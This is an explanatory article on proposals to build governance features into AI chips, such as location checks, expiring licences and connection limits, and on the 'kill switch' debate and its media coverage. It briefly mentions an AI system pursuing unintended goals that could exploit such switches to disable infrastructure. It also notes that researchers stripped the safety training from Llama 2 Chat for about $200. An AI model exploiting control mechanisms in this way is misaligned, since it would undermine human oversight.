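# The "kill switch" label and the reception of AI chip governance proposals

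## What AI chip controls do and what counts as a kill switch

AI chip governance is the use of features built into processors, or attached to them, to help enforce rules about who may use those processors, where and for what. An AI chip is a processor, such as Nvidia's H100, built to train and run artificial intelligence models in data centres. Since January 2024, researchers and American lawmakers have proposed features that would report where such a chip is, prove what software it is running, or stop it from working unless it has permission. Researchers first called these features on-chip governance mechanisms. Many now use a broader term, hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs), for any hardware-backed feature that serves a policy goal. Journalists, security specialists, Chinese officials and chipmakers have often called them "kill switches" or "backdoors". Whether either term fits depends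 on the feature, because some can only send a report and others can shut down a data centre.

### Why governments control AI chips

Advanced AI chips are easier to control than datasets or algorithms, which anyone can copy and send abroad, because chips are physical objects and very few companies can make advanced ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, ASML of the Netherlands is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print them, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. High-end AI chips also made up less than 0.00025 per cent of all chip production as of 2023, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), so rules about them need hardly affect other electronics.

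The United States has used this position since October 2022, when its Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced chips to China. It tightened the limits a year later, and in April 2025 it extended them to the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. Smugglers responded with what officials call diversion, the movement of an exported chip to a place or user that its export permission does not allow. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI computing power. The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mostly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected.

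Paperwork and visits have not closed the gap. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro over a scheme that included dummy servers with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers for inspectors to count, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026). In October 2026 the authorities arrested the owner of a Californian server business over an alleged $300 million of diverted equipment. In cases like his, investigators worked backwards from shipping and payment records months or years later. The chips themselves "reported nothing", according to *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a design for a chip that would report.

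### Features that report

Most of the other features depend on remote attestation, in which a chip sends someone elsewhere cryptographic proof of its identity or of the software it is running. The manufacturer fuses a secret number, the private key, into the chip, where the owner should be unable to read it. The chip takes a measurement, such as a fingerprint of its firmware (the low-level software that controls it), and signs it with the private key. The recipient uses a matching public key to confirm that the signature came from that chip and that nobody altered the message on the way. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 mechanisms, notes that Nvidia's H100 already has such a key and can attest. Cloud companies use attestation to check that nobody has tampered with their machines.

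Location verification means checking where a chip is. Satellite positioning is unreliable for this because the signals often fail to reach the inside of a data centre and can be faked. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes an attack that faked them for about $200. Most proposals time a reply instead. A "landmark" server at a known position sends the chip a fresh challenge. The chip signs an answer with its private key and returns it. The server checks the signature to confirm that the right chip replied, and records how long the exchange took.

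The time puts a ceiling on the distance. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, and the signal has to go out and come back. If *t* is the whole round trip in milliseconds, the greatest possible distance in kilometres is

*D* = 200 × *t*/2.

If a server in Singapore receives a chip's reply after 10 ms, the signal had 5 ms to travel each way, so the chip is within about 1,000 km of the server. The nearest Chinese city is almost 2,000 km away, which means the chip cannot be in China.

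Congestion, detours and slow processing all delay the reply, which can only make a chip look farther away than it is. Detours are common. IAPS gives the example of a message from Moscow to New York that covered 11,050 km, though the straight-line distance is about 7,500 km. If the chip near Singapore took 30 ms to answer, its maximum possible distance would rise to 3,000 km. A circle of that radius includes southern China, so the server could no longer rule China out, though it would have no evidence that the chip was there. Replies to several landmarks narrow the area, since the chip must lie where all the circles overlap. An owner who deliberately slows the replies only widens the circles, and AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* points out that an absurdly wide result is a warning sign.

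Making a distant chip look near is harder. One way is to extract the private key and load it into a second device close to the server. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) treats this as the main security problem. Another way is to exploit the verifier's allowance for ordinary internet delays by using a private, uncongested fibre line. Rajaraman and colleagues estimate that each spare millisecond hides about 100 km of cable. A verifier could account for faster routes, such as radio links, by assuming that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, which no signal can exceed. The 10 ms reply would then prove only that the chip was within 1,500 km. Despite these weaknesses, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded that timed checks backed by a small number of physical inspections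 would be the most effective approach.

Nothing in this exchange can switch a chip off. The server receives a signature and a number, and people decide what to do about them. Avellar and Grunewald say that such methods detect violations and that enforcement needs an investigation afterwards. IAPS describes its scheme as a way for owners to make verifiable claims about their own chips. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) likewise recommended software with which an owner could prove that a chip was not in China. Critics can point to the same IAPS report, which mentions that regulators might one day remotely lock down chips that turned up in the wrong country. That is a reason to watch what comes after a location check, but it does not make the check itself an off switch.

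### Features that restrict

An operating licence is a digital permission that an owner must keep renewing for a chip to go on working. The research organisation RAND, which published a version in 2024, calls it offline licensing. O'Gara and colleagues break the idea into a licence, a meter and a throttle:

1. The issuer, perhaps a regulator, writes a small file that names one chip and a permitted amount of work, and signs it with the issuer's own private key.
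2. The chip checks the signature against a public key held in memory that nobody can alter. It also checks the device number, which prevents sharing between chips, and a serial number that rises with each licence, which prevents re-use.
3. A meter counts the work, for instance in clock cycles.
4. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip shuts down or slows until a new licence arrives. In RAND's version, Ansari reports, it falls to 1 per cent of its performance.

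The permission runs out without anyone sending a stop signal. The researcher James Petrie has designed a stricter form, in which thousands of small circuits spread across the chip each block a piece of essential logic once their allowance is gone. Ansari compares it to a deadman's switch, the device that halts a train if the driver lets go. A milder commercial system, Intel On Demand, already sells customers licences to unlock functions of processors they own.

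Limits on connecting chips leave each chip running but restrict what an owner can build from many of them. Developers train the largest models on thousands of chips that exchange data at very high speed. In a "fixed set", the manufacturer lets a chosen group of chips communicate quickly among themselves but only slowly with anything outside. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips whose outside link could carry the text a finished model produces but not the much larger flow of data that joint training requires. Alternatively, each chip could check the identity of its neighbours and block links to more than a set number, which a regulator could raise or lower. O'Gara and colleagues would also have chips disable themselves when they detect tampering, so designs that limit connections can also include a shutdown mechanism. Connection limits may be becoming less useful, because start-ups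 cited by Ansari have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds.

Geofencing combines a location check with a throttle, so that a chip works fully only in permitted places. IAPS calls it region locking and compares it to printer cartridges that don't work in a printer from another region. A chip that cannot verify its location might stop altogether or just have slower links to other chips. *5G CATS*, by Rajaraman and colleagues, proposes a detailed design in which a mobile-network radio sits in the same package as the processor, and the chip gets a short lease each time it passes a location check. The chip computes only while its lease is valid, so cutting the radio link also stops it once the lease expires.

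Their simulations also show how such a feature could hurt an owner who has done nothing wrong, because any cut-off strict enough to catch smugglers occasionally rejects an honest reply. Under an older rule, which destroys the chip's key after a single failure, 11 of 20 honest chips locked permanently within 1,000 checks. With leases, no honest chip stopped for longer than one round.

### Kill switch, backdoor, spyware and tracking

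Public debate often runs these words together, though each makes a different accusation.

A kill switch is a feature that lets someone other than the owner stop a chip. A remote shutdown command qualifies, and so do operating licences and geofences, because whoever issues the permission can stop the chip by withholding it. Not all specialists define the term this broadly. Ansari discusses Petrie's licence-checking circuits as "hardware kill switches", but Koopmanschap and Barten, who compare eight proposals for international AI agreements, list kill switches, offline licensing and bandwidth limits as separate measures. The broad definition suits the public argument better, since the owner loses the use of the chip either way. The mechanism still matters, because an owner can try to block a shutdown command by disconnecting the chip from the network, but doing so won't stop a licence from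 expiring. A year-long licence gives its issuer little power in a sudden crisis, though a one-day licence gives almost as much as a shutdown command.

A backdoor is a way into a system that bypasses its normal protections and is usually hidden from its owner. A licence that the manufacturer documents and the buyer knows about is a restriction, possibly a harsh one, but not a backdoor. It can still be insecure. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that favours location checks, says the checks would introduce no new hardware vulnerabilities because they rely on attestation functions already in the chips. That argument applies to the hardware, but not to a stolen key or a badly protected landmark server, and O'Gara and colleagues accept that chip owners may fear leaks wherever a chip has to send data out. A flaw of that kind is a vulnerability, and it becomes a backdoor when someone plants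 it or keeps it in place for their own use.

Spyware collects information about what a user does and passes it on without the user's agreement, while tracking records where a thing is. A timed reply is a crude form of tracking. IAPS estimates its precision at 10 to 1,000 km, and the reply contains no information about the work on the chip. Other proposed features would disclose more, such as meters that show how much computing an owner has done and, in some designs, classification of the work as AI training or something else. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* that governments could turn hardware monitoring on people who use their chips for legitimate purposes. This warning applies most to metering and classification.

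### Five questions to ask of any feature

Five questions separate the accusations from one another:

1. Can the feature stop or slow the chip?
2. Who decides?
3. Does stopping need a signal, or only a lapsed permission?
4. Is the feature disclosed?
5. Can the owner refuse it?

The table gives the answers for the usual published designs, with a remote shutdown command added for comparison.

| Feature | Stops or slows the chip? | Who decides? | Signal or lapse? | Disclosed? | Can the owner refuse? |
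|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote attestation | No | No one; the recipient only reads a report | Neither | Yes | Yes, unless a law or contract requires it |
| Location verification | No | No one; the verifier only judges the reply | Neither | Yes | Yes if voluntary; under a mandate, silence invites an inspection |
| Operating licence | Yes | The licence issuer | Lapse | Yes | No; without a licence the chip stops or slows |
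| Limits on connecting chips | Slows large groups of chips | The manufacturer, or a regulator that sets the cap | Neither for a fixed set; a signal for an adjustable cap | Yes | No |
| Geofencing | Yes | Whoever sets the permitted places | Usually a lapse, after a failed or missing check | Yes | No |
| Remote shutdown command | Yes | Whoever holds the command key | Signal | Depends on the maker | No |

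The first five features are marked "yes" under disclosure because the table describes published designs. A manufacturer or a government could build any of them in secret, and "backdoor" would then be a fair word for it.

Advocates of these features disagree most about whether a chip's operator should be able to refuse them. Nvidia's tracking software is voluntary, and Rajaraman and colleagues object that an operator who installs it can also remove it. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could keep the ability to restrain advanced AI, goes further and proposes always-on location checks, so that a chip must prove where it is to function at all. A smuggler could not escape such a check by ignoring it, but the check would then be a geofence, and whoever ran it could stop the chip.

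## The CNAS and RAND reports of early 2024 and the first objections

The first detailed proposals already combined reporting with restriction. When the US Commerce Department tightened its chip rules in October 2023, it also asked the public for technical solutions that might allow some exports to continue. *FLI Response to Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Request for Comments* (Chaudhry and Klein, 2024) welcomed the request on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on existential risk. Two think tanks published fuller designs early in 2024. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, released *Secure, Governable Chips* on 8 January, and RAND released *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*. In March, Daniel Castro attacked both in *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI*, an article for the Center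 for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank.

### The CNAS proposal

CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, begins with the faults of export controls. To work, they argue, the controls have to cover many products and buyers. That costs American firms sales, gives foreign manufacturers a reason to do without American parts, and annoys partner countries, and smugglers still get through. If chips could enforce rules themselves, the government could restrict particular users or uses and leave other customers alone. The same hardware might later support international agreements on AI, for instance by letting a developer prove how much computation a training run had used.

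The CNAS report anticipated suspicion, stating that on-chip governance requires neither secret monitoring of users nor insecure "back doors". CNAS (2024) announced it as a way to reduce security risks while protecting privacy. The report recommends two tools, verification and operating licences. Verification lets a chip's user prove a claim to someone else, such as how much computation or which dataset went into a training run. The chip produces the proof inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the processor that the rest of the machine cannot tamper with, so the user need not hand over the data itself. Verification alone only produces a report, but the operating licence is openly described as an enforcement mechanism. With it, a user who refused a legally required check could lose the use of the chip, as could an owner who had acquired one in breach of an export agreement.

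A hardened "security module" on every high-performance data-centre chip would check that the chip's firmware and software were valid and up to date and, where a licence applied, that the licence was current. If either check failed, the module would block the chip from operating. The firmware check has an ordinary security purpose, since it would force owners to install fixes when flaws were found. But it also gives whoever approves the firmware a second way to stop a chip, and a way to change the rules after the sale. CNAS sees this flexibility as an advantage and imagines the government updating export regulations through a software update.

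Much of the technology was already in use. iPhones block unauthorised apps, Google remotely checks that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres, and many multiplayer games rely on a security chip to stop cheating. Companies don't usually design such products to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the hardware, so CNAS considers minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings. A covert cheat wants to escape detection, so a chip that permanently shows signs of tampering may be secure enough if inspectors visit occasionally. If the owner cheats openly, the chip has to resist the attack by itself. CNAS estimates that leading firms could achieve adequate hardware security in 18 months to four years. Meanwhile, firmware updates could put early operating licences on chips bound for places with a high risk of diversion.

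CNAS made six recommendations:

1. The White House should order a working group, led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), to get the mechanisms into all export-controlled data-centre chips.
2. The Commerce Department should reward firms that develop them with "advance export market commitments". It might promise not to extend controls to new countries, or relax its presumption against sales to lower-risk customers in China.
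3. NIST should coordinate funding for research outside the chip companies, for example on tamper-proof enclosures.
4. The Commerce Department should vary export permissions according to the security of each device, while the Department of Homeland Security pays outsiders to find flaws.
5. American diplomats and trade officials should agree standards with allies, above all Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan.
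6. Chip firms should start early, before any rule obliges them to.

CNAS added that governments would not have to use the features as soon as they became mandatory, but that having them in place would allow a quick response to a new threat. A foreign buyer, however, would be paying for a chip with a dormant restriction whose terms nobody has written yet.

### Offline licensing and the fixed set

RAND's report, by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, sets out two mechanisms. Offline licensing is RAND's version of the operating licence. Suppose a chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and receives a licence for 2.6 × 10²¹ operations. Running at full speed, it exhausts the licence in

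2.6 × 10²¹ ÷ 10¹⁵ = 2.6 × 10⁶ seconds,

or about 30 days. Nobody sends the chip a command on the thirtieth day. Its meter reaches zero, it finds no new licence, and it stops. At half speed the licence would last 60 days, because the meter counts work and not time. At the 1 per cent of normal speed that RAND's version allows after expiry, the next 30 days' worth of work would take more than eight years. For most owners that is as good as a stop.

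Petrie (2024), who supported the idea, soon proposed a way to add offline licensing to existing AI chips through a firmware update, in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*. He estimated that a trial version would take three months of work and a sturdier one six. This is much less than CNAS's 18 months because his design accepts that an attacker with expensive equipment might defeat it. Nvidia had already restricted cryptocurrency mining on some of its products in 2021, and Petrie thought a licence would probably be simpler, since the chip would not have to tell one kind of work from another.

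Petrie's meter counts clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a processor's work. The sample licence in his paper allows 10¹⁵ of them, which a chip running at 1.5 billion cycles a second would use in just under eight days. The chip does not need an internet connection, because its owner could email the device number to the regulator and load the licence that came back. The regulator could also refuse to issue one, which Petrie presents as a benefit. If a developer's AI system had very dangerous capabilities, regulators could withhold new licences and wait for the old ones to run out.

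Some engineering details affect how much power the issuer gets. To prevent re-use, the chip has to record each licence in memory that its owner cannot rewrite, and Petrie thinks there may be only tens or hundreds of spare bits. If each licence uses one bit, 60 bits would last about five years with 30-day licences. A chip with fewer spare bits would need longer licences, so the regulator could not stop it as quickly. An owner could also stockpile licences, so Petrie suggests that regulators demand proof that a chip has used its old ones before they issue more. But owners could also lose licence time, because his simplest design loses any unused allowance when the chip powers down. A power cut on the tenth day of a 30-day licence would waste the remaining 20 days, and an owner without a spare licence would have to ask for another.

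RAND's other mechanism is the fixed set, which restricts communication between chips. According to Castro, it is meant to let American companies export small clusters, or devices such as games consoles that contain advanced chips, without letting a buyer combine them into a supercomputer. The restriction would not affect someone using a console to play games.

### Castro's case against "kill switches"

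Castro illustrates offline licensing with an example in which Nvidia sells 10,000 chips to a technology company in India. The company later resells them to a Chinese firm or lets the Chinese military use them. Nvidia or the American government then refuses further licences, and the chips become useless. The example fairly describes what both think tanks had in mind.

It leaves out the delay before the chips stop. If all 10,000 chips had just received the 30-day licence in the example above, they could still perform 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" once its training exceeds 10²⁵ operations, a threshold that Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024) also cite in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*. A buyer who had lost permission could therefore still train one model that was very large by the standards of 2024. Shorter licences would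 prevent this, but honest customers would have to ask for permission more often.

The CNAS and RAND proposals are harder to defend when the chips never leave India. An Indian company would lose the use of machines in its own building because someone in the United States objected to one of its customers. Castro expected even close allies to resent this power. There was some evidence for this. Bernabei and colleagues report that France's AI Commission had accused President Biden's executive order on AI of reinforcing American dominance, although the order put no controls inside chips. CNAS wanted its module on all export-controlled data-centre chips, so allies would have owned the hardware for a shutdown even if no licence applied to them at first.

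How much they should worry depends on who issues the licences. Castro considers licences issued by the chipmaker or by a third party such as the American government. Petrie suggests that each licence could need signatures from several regulators, or from a set fraction of them such as two-thirds, to limit the damage if a thief stole one regulator's key. The fraction also has a political effect that he does not spell out. With three regulators, if any two can issue a licence, no single government can stop a chip by refusing to sign, but if all three must sign, each has a kill switch. A two-thirds rule would answer much of Castro's objection, provided the regulators were independent of one another and Washington agreed to share the power.

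Castro's argument from reciprocity is harder to answer. American officials had recently warned that China might remotely access or disable cars on American roads and cranes in American ports, and they were already arguing over TikTok and Chinese drones. Castro writes that they would be outraged if another government put similar controls in products sold to Americans. A defender could reply that the think tanks had published their designs, whereas officials feared hidden access to the cranes. That would be a good answer to a charge of planting backdoors, but Castro does not make that charge. Publishing the designs does little to help a port that cannot unload ships or a data centre whose licence has run out.

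Castro also argues that the mechanisms would raise costs, offer customers no benefit, and drive them to foreign competitors. The parts need not be expensive. CSIS's *Trusted Chips*, by Andreas Schumacher, puts add-on security hardware for a laptop or phone at less than $30, though a module that could resist tampering by its owner would presumably cost more. Lost sales are a bigger concern, because American chip firms make more than 80 per cent of their sales abroad. In *SIA Comments to BIS on Advanced Computing IFR* (2024), the Semiconductor Industry Association told the Commerce Department that foreign customers were avoiding American parts, even where no control applied to them, because they feared delays and future rules. The association was writing about export controls in general, but a chip with a dormant licence would give the same customers another reason to buy elsewhere.

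CNAS could also use this evidence, because it offered on-chip mechanisms as an alternative to the broad controls that were driving buyers away. Castro compares a chip that has the mechanism with the same chip without it, and on that comparison the plain chip is more attractive. CNAS is considering chips that a firm might otherwise be barred from selling, and Petrie likewise argues that licensing could open markets that export rules had closed. Castro does not discuss this trade of on-chip mechanisms for market access. Its value depends on the government easing its controls in return, and his summary of RAND's report gives some reason to doubt that it would, since RAND meant its mechanisms to complement export controls, not replace them. CNAS returned to the idea in December 2024, proposing that hardware with agreed features be exempt from new restrictions.

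On the objection that customers would get nothing, O'Gara and colleagues point out that this kind of hardware could also protect AI models from theft. That protection would be worth paying for, but a manufacturer could sell it without requiring customers to renew a licence, which would be of no value to them.

### How well the label fits

Judged by the five questions, "kill switch" is an accurate name for offline licensing, since the issuer can stop a chip by letting its license expire. Castro describes this correctly. He could have made the same complaint about the firmware check in CNAS's security module, but he does not mention it.

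The label fits the fixed set badly, because each chip keeps working and nobody has to renew anything after the sale. The manufacturer might regain some power if the owner had to ask it to add a replacement for a broken chip to the set. Supporters do class the fixed set as a restriction. The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* lists it beside offline licensing as a way to enforce rules. Castro calls it much narrower than licensing and "significantly less controversial", but his headline and opening paragraph still count it among the "kill switches", so anyone who read no further would have missed the distinction.

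Verification alone cannot stop a chip, because it only produces a proof about a training run. Castro does not claim that it can. He says operators who refused to report might be unable to renew their licences, which is what CNAS proposes. His description of the CNAS package is accurate, but it would not apply to a scheme that had verification without licences.

Fist had defended the CNAS proposal in January, before Castro's article appeared. In *Etching AI Controls Into Silicon Could Keep Doomsday at Bay* (Knight, 2024), he told *Wired* that there was a precedent in the seismometers that make test-ban treaties enforceable by detecting underground nuclear tests. They are a precedent for verification but not for a licence that stops a chip, because a seismometer records an explosion and cannot prevent one. Fist also described protocols that would let a developer deploy a model only after it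 scored well enough on a safety evaluation. Such a rule could stop American companies as well as smugglers, which goes well beyond the Indian example.

Petrie's paper, published in April, contains a better defence of licensing. He argues that owners would probably prefer occasional, mostly automated paperwork to a system that let regulators monitor and control their chips remotely. A licence is less intrusive in that it can work without revealing what the chip is doing, but it still lets the regulator stop the chip.

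### Early objections on security and privacy

Other critics doubted that the mechanisms would work. Chris Rohlf (2024), a security specialist, compared both think tanks' proposals to digital rights management, which publishers use to stop people copying films and games. The government, like a film studio, would be trying to control a device that its opponent owns and can take apart. CNAS had discussed the track record of similar products, and the iPhone component that protects sensitive data had held up fairly well. Rohlf replied that a state trying to evade export controls would spend far more than anyone spends breaking into iPhones, and that designers should expect it to find and exploit every flaw.

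Rohlf was most concerned about flaws that work on every chip. If one programming error lets an attacker bypass the licence check, unlocking 10,000 chips takes little more work than unlocking one. The work grows with the number of chips if the attacker has to extract a different secret key from each one with special equipment. Rohlf wanted designs that forced attackers to work chip by chip, and Petrie agreed that easy attacks on thousands of chips were the ones to prevent. Petrie also pointed out that an owner who finds a flaw in one version of the firmware can keep exploiting it by never installing the next. CNAS's module would require the update, so the same feature that makes it a kill switch also has a security benefit.

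Rohlf went further and argued that the mechanism would give no protection unless every chip covered by the export controls had it, because an adversary would buy the chips without it. That overstates the point, since disabling the newest chips would still hurt a buyer who had to make do with older ones, and Petrie hoped to reach some chips already sold through firmware updates. But Petrie admitted that owners might need a legal order, or a threat to their warranties or future purchases, before they would install a restriction on hardware they had already paid for.

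Rohlf's and Castro's objections could reinforce each other, although they may seem to conflict, since a licence that any determined state can break is not much of a kill switch. An Indian cloud company without a hardware laboratory would remain dependent on its licence, while a Chinese military contractor with one might remove the restriction from its chips. The restriction would then fall hardest on the customers Washington had least reason to stop.

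Bernabei and colleagues, writing for the legal site *Lawfare* in May 2024, were sympathetic to controls on computing power but raised doubts about verification. They asked who would do it, how the verifiers would keep the information secure, and whether collecting it would violate privacy or expose trade secrets. They gave the example of the iPhone feature that blocks unauthorised apps. If the law let the FBI use such a mechanism for a national database of chip use and location, they expected companies to resist, as Apple did in 2016 when the FBI demanded access to a suspected terrorist's phone. The FBI paid a private firm to break into the phone before a court could hear the dispute, so the legal question was left unresolved.

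They proposed limiting what a chip may report. It could disclose whether a training run had passed a set amount of computation, or provide snapshots of the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), but not the training data. This is narrower than CNAS's suggestion that a developer might prove which dataset it had used, but disclosing weights is still serious because anyone who obtains a full set can run the model. A chip that sent only a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights would avoid that danger. CNAS's trusted execution environment is meant to do the same by letting a user prove a claim without revealing the data behind it.

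## The Cambridge-led paper on computing power and the headlines it received

On 14 February 2024, between the CNAS report and Castro's attack on it, nineteen researchers published a much broader study of how governments could use computing power to regulate AI. Three institutes at the University of Cambridge led the work with OpenAI and the Centre for the Governance of AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) sets out twelve policy ideas, and the researchers disagreed about which of them, if any, would be desirable. Within days, technology sites were reporting that scientists wanted "kill switches" to prevent an AI apocalypse. The paper does contain a mechanism that fits the term, but it takes up only a page or two of a main text of more than 70.

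### What the paper proposed

About seven pages of the paper concern visibility, or what governments can find out about who has computing power and how they use it. Cloud companies could identify their largest customers and report heavy use. An international registry could record each transfer of an AI chip between producers, sellers and resellers, with an identifier on every chip so auditors could trace missing ones. Chips could also keep cryptographic logs that let a developer prove how much computation a training run had used. None of these measures needs an off switch in the chip, though reporting could still lead to a shutdown. After a harmful incident, regulators could ask the cloud company to stop the system responsible, much as web hosts take down sites that sell illegal drugs.

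Another eleven pages cover allocation, meaning who gets the chips. Governments could subsidise computing for beneficial research, spread it more evenly between countries, or jointly fund an international laboratory modelled on CERN. The most far-reaching idea is a reserve that would buy up new chips when AI was advancing faster than society could adapt. In one example, customers receive half of the chips they ordered over the previous six months, and the reserve buys the rest and holds them for at least another six months. Chips already in use would keep working. Sastry and colleagues call the power to set the pace of a whole technical field "sweeping", and the reserve might hold back more computing than a licence on exported chips would. None of the retellings compared below mentions the reserve.

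The four enforcement ideas take up about seven pages, and two of them would leave the chips running. Regulators could limit fast connections between chips, as in RAND's fixed set, or have cloud companies refuse large amounts of computing to customers who had not submitted, for example, an audit of their model.

Sastry and colleagues go further in the passage on remote enforcement, where they say chips could attest to a regulator that they were operating legitimately, and "cease to operate if not". They apply this to export controls. A co-processor on the chip would hold a signed certificate, which the regulator would renew periodically and the chipmaker would administer. If the certificate expired, the chip would stop or slow down. This is essentially the operating licence that CNAS had proposed a month earlier, and "kill switch" fits it for the same reason. Firmware updates could also change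 the rules after the sale, as with CNAS's security module.

The remaining idea would divide control of a metaphorical "start switch" among several parties, such as regulators, independent auditors or an international body. A chip would begin a large training run only after all of them had signed it cryptographically. Nuclear weapons have comparable locks, called permissive action links, which need more than one authorised person to open them. The arrangement would stop a reckless developer from acting alone, but it would also give every signatory a veto. Suppose five parties each approve 90 per cent of the harmless runs put to them, and decide independently. All five would approve only

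0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59,

or 59 per cent. Under the two-thirds rule that Petrie suggested for licences two months later, any four signatures would be enough, and about 92 per cent of the harmless runs could go ahead. The signatories would also need to know enough about each run to judge it, and developers might regard those details as trade secrets.

### The risks the authors named

Sastry and colleagues used the phrase "kill switches" themselves, in a chapter on risks. They warned that such mechanisms could make chips less secure and let others manipulate them, citing "Who Controls the Off Switch?", a paper Ross Anderson and Shailendra Fuloria presented at a 2010 conference on smart electricity grids. Criminals, or an AI system pursuing goals its makers did not intend, might use the mechanism to disable computing infrastructure. Sastry and colleagues concluded that remote enforcement might be justified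 only where the expected harm from AI was extremely high.

The paper's other warnings include much of what critics later raised. Monitoring could expose private activity or trade secrets, and a regulator that collected such information would attract spies. Licensing could slow economic growth. Control over computing could also help companies capture their regulators or help governments suppress dissent.

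The researchers also doubted how much control over chips could achieve. Better algorithms let developers reach a given level of performance with less computing each year, and some specialised models need little computing. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a hundredth of the computation used for GPT-4. Restrictions on the chips in large data centres would also not have stopped other researchers from removing the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat, which they had done with one graphics processor and $200.

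The paper therefore proposes safeguards. It recommends that governments exempt consumer hardware and small-scale computing, protect privacy, and reserve these controls for harms too large to compensate for afterwards. It also recommends that they review the rules at least once a year and allow appeals to the courts. The paper calls technical enforcement "highly speculative" and offers the mechanisms as subjects for research.

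### From "start switch" to "kill switch"

The University of Cambridge's *Artificial intelligence* announcement opened with the chip registry, then mentioned limits on connecting chips and the "start switch". Further down, it referred to technology for "remote disabling of AI chips in extreme circumstances" and said the ideas were exploratory and carried risks. It did not mention the expiring licence. "Extreme circumstances" reflects the paper's caution about when to use remote enforcement, but the paper's worked example was enforcing export controls, which would require every covered chip to have its licence renewed regularly. A summary from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, one of the Cambridge institutes, listed "remote enforcement" among the options without explaining that a chip might stop working.

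The university made at least one mistake of its own. It reported that the researchers said a registry could lead to a black market in untraceable "ghost chips". The paper discusses ghost chips mainly to explain that they would be very hard to make, because almost nobody can build a factory for advanced processors.

Some outlets stayed close to the announcement. Health Tech World's *Aim AI policies at hardware to ensure safety, experts say* (2024) began with the registry and kept the phrase "start switch". But The Register, a technology news site, used the headline "Scientists propose AI apocalypse kill switches", and Slashdot repeated the headline on 16 February above a long extract from the article.

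The extract is much better than the headline. It covers the registry, the reporting rules and the risk they pose to privacy. It quotes the description of the licence almost in full and warns that criminals might attack the switch. It ends with the proposals to share computing more widely.

PC Gamer's *AI kill switches have been proposed by several academic institutions* drew on The Register's coverage but kept little beyond the switches. It quoted the passage about chips that "cease to operate", described the certificate accurately, and mentioned the nuclear locks. The article left out the registry and every risk named in the paper, and instead added a reference to Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films, and its own opinion that remote restrictions were "prudent".

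HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* kept some of the paper's warnings, including that such a switch would appeal to hackers. But it described regulators verifying "the legitimacy of an AI" and shutting it down if it misbehaves, whereas in the paper they verify that people are operating chips legitimately. The licence design cannot detect a misbehaving AI, because the chip only checks a certificate and someone else has to decide whether to renew it.

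| Part of the paper | University of Cambridge | Slashdot | PC Gamer | HotHardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Reporting by cloud companies | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Allocation of computing | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Limits on connecting chips | Yes | No | No | No |
| Expiring licence | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shared control of training runs | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
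| Risks named by the authors | Yes | Yes | No | Some |

The expiring licence was the only item that all three technology sites reported, and the university's announcement left out only that item. The sites' accounts of how the licence worked were mostly accurate. All three also mentioned American limits on chip sales to China, but none explained that the licence was meant to help enforce such limits.

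### Stopping smugglers and stopping AI systems

The other purpose came from the researchers, not the journalists. Sastry and colleagues introduce remote enforcement as a response to AI systems that pose catastrophic risks, before they turn to exports. In January, Knight had already reported Fist's suggestion that a developer might have to pass a safety evaluation before deploying a model. In both cases, however, the licence restrains a person or company that breaks a rule, whereas the headlines described stopping a machine that rebels.

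Knight's article also described a November 2023 demonstration in which the Future of Life Institute and Mithril Security, a start-up, used the security module of an Intel processor in a cryptographic scheme to restrict unauthorised use of an AI model. Such a scheme is at most a kill switch for the model, because refusing permission would lock the model but the processor could still run other programs.

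Several Slashdot readers thought a kill switch pointless because anyone can unplug a computer. Another replied that Americans do not control the electricity in a Chinese data centre, and that the feature was meant to disable chips against their owners' wishes. This reader called it digital rights management, a comparison Rohlf also made, and denied that it was a kill switch, though by the definition used here it is both. The reader's point about purpose still matters, because operators who lose control of an AI system usually want to stop it and can cut the power themselves, whereas a smuggler wants the chips to keep running, so only a restriction inside the chip will help.

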